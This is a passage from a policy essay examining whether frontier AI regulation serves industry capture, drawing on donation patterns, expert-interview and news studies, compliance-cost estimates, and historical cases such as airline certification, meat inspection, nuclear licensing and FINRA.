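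The pattern of donations does not match the charge of capture. OpenAI's president and some of its main investors funded the campaign against strict rules, while OpenAI itself was becoming more open to mandatory assessments. Anthropic funded the other side, so a critic can fairly say that a leading developer is financing candidates who want more regulation. But the opposing group, Leading the Future, raised at least as much, and its donors would profit just as directly from lighter rules. The $8.1 million spent against Bores was also a warning to other legislators, and its effect on them would not appear in election results.

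### What 17 experts said in 2024

The most careful study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, relies on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in early 2024 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. The team interviewed one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, three Europeans and one Briton. The other six interviews were with people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

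They define capture in two parts: a policy goes against the public interest, and it does so because industry influenced officials. Influence alone does not count, and neither does a bad policy that officials arrived at unaided. The interviewers showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. The experts most often chose these:

| Channel | Interviews | An example from the study |
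|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies publish voluntary safety policies that become the starting point for laws |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and supply computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and well-known executives |
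| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies sponsor articles and events |

Most of the experts feared that industry would weaken or prevent regulation, but most did not think that companies had already captured American policy. The use of AI rules against competitors came up in only three interviews. One economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter compared with "billion-dollar training runs". A former congressional staffer described something closer to the critics' worry, in which large companies get their existing practices written into law and competitors have to pay to catch up.

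That second remark fits SB 53 and the European Code of Practice fairly well, since both depend on safety frameworks like those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written. The effect on competition is probably smaller in California because SB 53 has a revenue test.

The study can show which channels informed observers noticed and how those channels work, but not how often each one changes a law. The sample was small and not random, the table of channels may have prompted some answers, and people inside the companies might have described their aims differently. The experts also disagreed about what regulation is for, naming 14 goals, so they could not have agreed on which policies count as captured. The findings are also dated, because the interviews took place before either super PAC network existed. Donations came up as important in only four interviews, though one more expert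 correctly predicted that they would come to matter.

Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some charges of capture that companies make in their own interest, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as one example.

### A count of capture in the news

In a larger 2026 study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which includes contested readings of copyright, privacy and antitrust law. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires regulatory restraint.

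All three are arguments for less regulation. Like the interviews, the articles therefore weigh against the theory that big companies want strict rules to shut out small ones. But the count depends on a broad definition of capture. A company that defends a disputed view of copyright in court may be wrong, or merely self-interested, without having captured any regulator. News coverage also over-represents conflict. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, which fits poorly with their call to treat its extent as an emergency.

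Older research on other industries measures influence more directly. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments on federal rules with the final texts. Agencies tended to change their rules as business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do so for other commenters. This matters for the FRONTIER Act because it leaves the independence of assessors and the content of safety frameworks largely to later regulations, and few people outside the industry will have the time or knowledge to comment on them.

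### What compliance costs

A rule that is expensive to follow can exclude newcomers even if nobody planned it. Official estimates of the cost are low, and they cover only part of what the laws now require.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of a high-risk AI system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The consultants who produced these figures broke the rules into tasks and priced the hours each would take. They estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Industry critics combined such figures into much larger totals, while the Commission's side replied that many companies already had quality management systems.

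These numbers do not cover the duties for models above 10^25 FLOP, which the proposal did not yet contain, but they give a sense of scale. At the upper estimate, setting up a quality system and maintaining it for three years costs about €540,000. If a euro equals a dollar, that is just under 2 percent of the invented company's three-year budget of $30 million, and about 0.005 percent for a company that spends $10 billion. The gap in relative burden is as wide as in the audit example, but neither company would abandon a model over this expense.

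The US Commerce Department estimated that at most 15 companies would have to file the regular reports it proposed in 2024, and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on them, or about 330 hours each. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, each company would pay about $67,000 a year, a tenth of a percent of what 10^26 operations cost at Heim and Koessler's price. Agencies have a reason to keep such estimates low, and this one covered only the paperwork, not the safety tests that companies would be reporting.

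Serious outside evaluation could cost far more than the audit example assumes. *The American Conservative* reports that Accenture's fee for evaluating Anthropic is $200 million a year, which, if correct, is 40 times the assumed figure. No challenger could afford that, though a consulting contract of that size may well include other work. The price of a licensed assessment lies somewhere between these two figures, and nobody will know where until assessors start quoting prices.

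Audits are a small expense for the leading companies compared with their political spending. Anthropic's gifts of about $40 million to Public First's parent organization would pay for eight years of audits at $5 million a year. The companies are presumably fighting over liability, delay and who has the authority to stop a release, which matter more to them than the cost of compliance.

### Airlines: forty years without a new trunk carrier

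The Civil Aeronautics Board is the clearest case of regulation that shut out competitors. From 1938, an airline needed the board's certificate to fly scheduled passengers between states. The large "trunk" airlines already in business received theirs automatically, while a newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. Stephen Breyer, in *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982), counts 79 applications from companies to enter the scheduled airline industry between 1950 and 1974, none of which the board granted. The board did let small regional airlines serve routes that the trunk airlines did not want.

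Fares in California show what passengers lost under the board's controls. The board had no power over flights within a state, and Michael Levine found in 1965 that the lowest fare from Los Angeles to San Francisco was about half the fare from Boston to Washington, a trip of similar length. Congress began to dismantle the controls in 1978, and new airlines entered quickly, though many soon failed.

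A 1992 review of the evidence by the economist Nancy Rose found that accident rates kept falling after airlines were deregulated. The Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency, had kept its powers to certify aircraft and crews. But Rose's earlier work found that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, had more accidents, so protected profits may have paid for some safety, though at a very high price.

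The parallel with AI permits is loose, because none of the American AI bills makes approval depend on whether the market needs another model, as the board did with airlines. The resemblance is closer where officials weigh an applicant's reputation and resources, as in the Center for AI Policy's bill, or allot computing power by country, as in the AI Diffusion Rule. The aviation agency that licensed for safety is the better precedent for an AI regulator, and it admitted newcomers while keeping its standards.

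### Meat: large packers and an inspection stamp

Federal meat inspection is the favorite example of historians who think big business wanted regulation. Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in June 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its account of Chicago's slaughterhouses. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), Gabriel Kolko argued that the large packers had favored federal inspection for years because a government stamp would reopen European markets that had restricted American meat. He argued that inspection would also burden smaller competitors.

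The packers defeated a plan to charge them a fee for each animal, so taxpayers paid for the inspectors. This is an almost pure case of Yandle's alliance of Baptists and bootleggers, since the reformers got inspection and the packers got it free. Small firms used safety arguments too. Gary Libecap traces an earlier inspection law, passed in 1891, partly to local slaughterhouses that claimed the Chicago packers' refrigerated beef came from diseased cattle.

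The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 did not close the industry to new firms. It covered only meat sold across state lines or abroad, so local slaughterhouses continued without federal inspection until Congress extended comparable standards to them in 1967. The exemption protected small businesses but left their customers less protected, and size thresholds in AI laws involve the same trade-off.

The effect on safety is hard to measure. Inspectors could remove visibly diseased carcasses, but they worked by sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. The government did not thoroughly modernize the method until 1996, three years after contaminated hamburgers had killed four children. Economists at the Agriculture Department later found that the new rules cost small plants more per pound than they cost large plants. An AI law that keeps 10^26 operations as its measure for decades could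 become outdated in the same way. The comparison is otherwise limited, because inspectors know what healthy meat looks like and AI evaluators have no comparable standard.

### Nuclear power: licenses that nobody used

Nuclear licensing resembles the strictest AI proposals most closely. An American utility traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, and the regulator judged safety in advance. Utilities later canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1975 and 1978, and after 1978 they ordered no more for about three decades. Two new reactors at Georgia's Vogtle plant received combined construction and operating licenses in 2012 and started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

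The evidence supports only part of the case that supporters of lighter rules make against the nuclear regulator. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attribute more than half of the increase in the cost of American nuclear plants from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labor. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules account for only some of that. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected.

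New reactor designers face a long wait for certification. NuScale, a start-up with a small reactor, applied at the end of 2016 and was certified in January 2023. Ten months later, its first customers canceled their project because the price had risen. An AI model would be obsolete after a six-year wait.

American commercial reactors have a good safety record. Even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released little radiation, and no member of the public is known to have died from radiation released in an accident at one of these reactors. But the established manufacturers gained little from licensing, since their orders disappeared along with everyone else's. Coal and gas companies gained the most, and pollution from coal killed many people. The case is therefore poor evidence for capture, but it does support the concern that a strict license may suppress a whole technology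 in favor of a less regulated substitute. For AI, the substitute might be open-weight models from abroad or models just below the threshold.

### Stockbrokers: an industry that polices itself

FINRA is the closest match to the licensed checkers of 2026 and to the industry-funded standards body that Hassabis proposed. Brokerage firms must join it and pay for it. It writes rules, examines members and can expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

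FINRA's membership has fallen by about a third since the organization took its present form in 2007, from roughly 5,000 firms to 3,300. An applicant may wait six months for a decision. This barrier to entry may explain part of the decline, but cheap online trading and mergers also drove out small brokers, and the causes are hard to separate.

FINRA's disciplinary record is mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public database and found that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of these found work in the industry within a year. Some firms seemed to specialize in hiring advisers with misconduct records. Andrew Tuch was more critical in *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (2014), which examined FINRA's disciplinary cases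 and found little enforcement against bankers over their treatment of corporate clients.

A body that its members finance may thus pursue small offenders more readily than powerful ones. FINRA's defenders can answer that retail customers need more protection than corporations with their own lawyers, and that FINRA itself makes the database public. The comparison with AI fails because FINRA has thousands of members and sees misconduct constantly, so it can learn from cases. An assessor of frontier models would have only a few clients and might have no catastrophes to learn from.

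### A cap has no track record

No government has enforced a hard cap on AI training, so nobody has observed how one affects competition. The permit requirements in the American bills never took effect either. Europe has the longest experience with a compute threshold, but developers don't need permission to cross it, and enforcement has barely begun.

A cap without exceptions might help challengers, because the leaders could no longer win by spending more, and smaller companies could catch up to the limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead favor incumbents, because it exempts existing models. A company that owned a closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP could keep selling it, while no newcomer could legally train one with as much computing power. The trunk airlines similarly got their certificates in 1938 because they were already operating.
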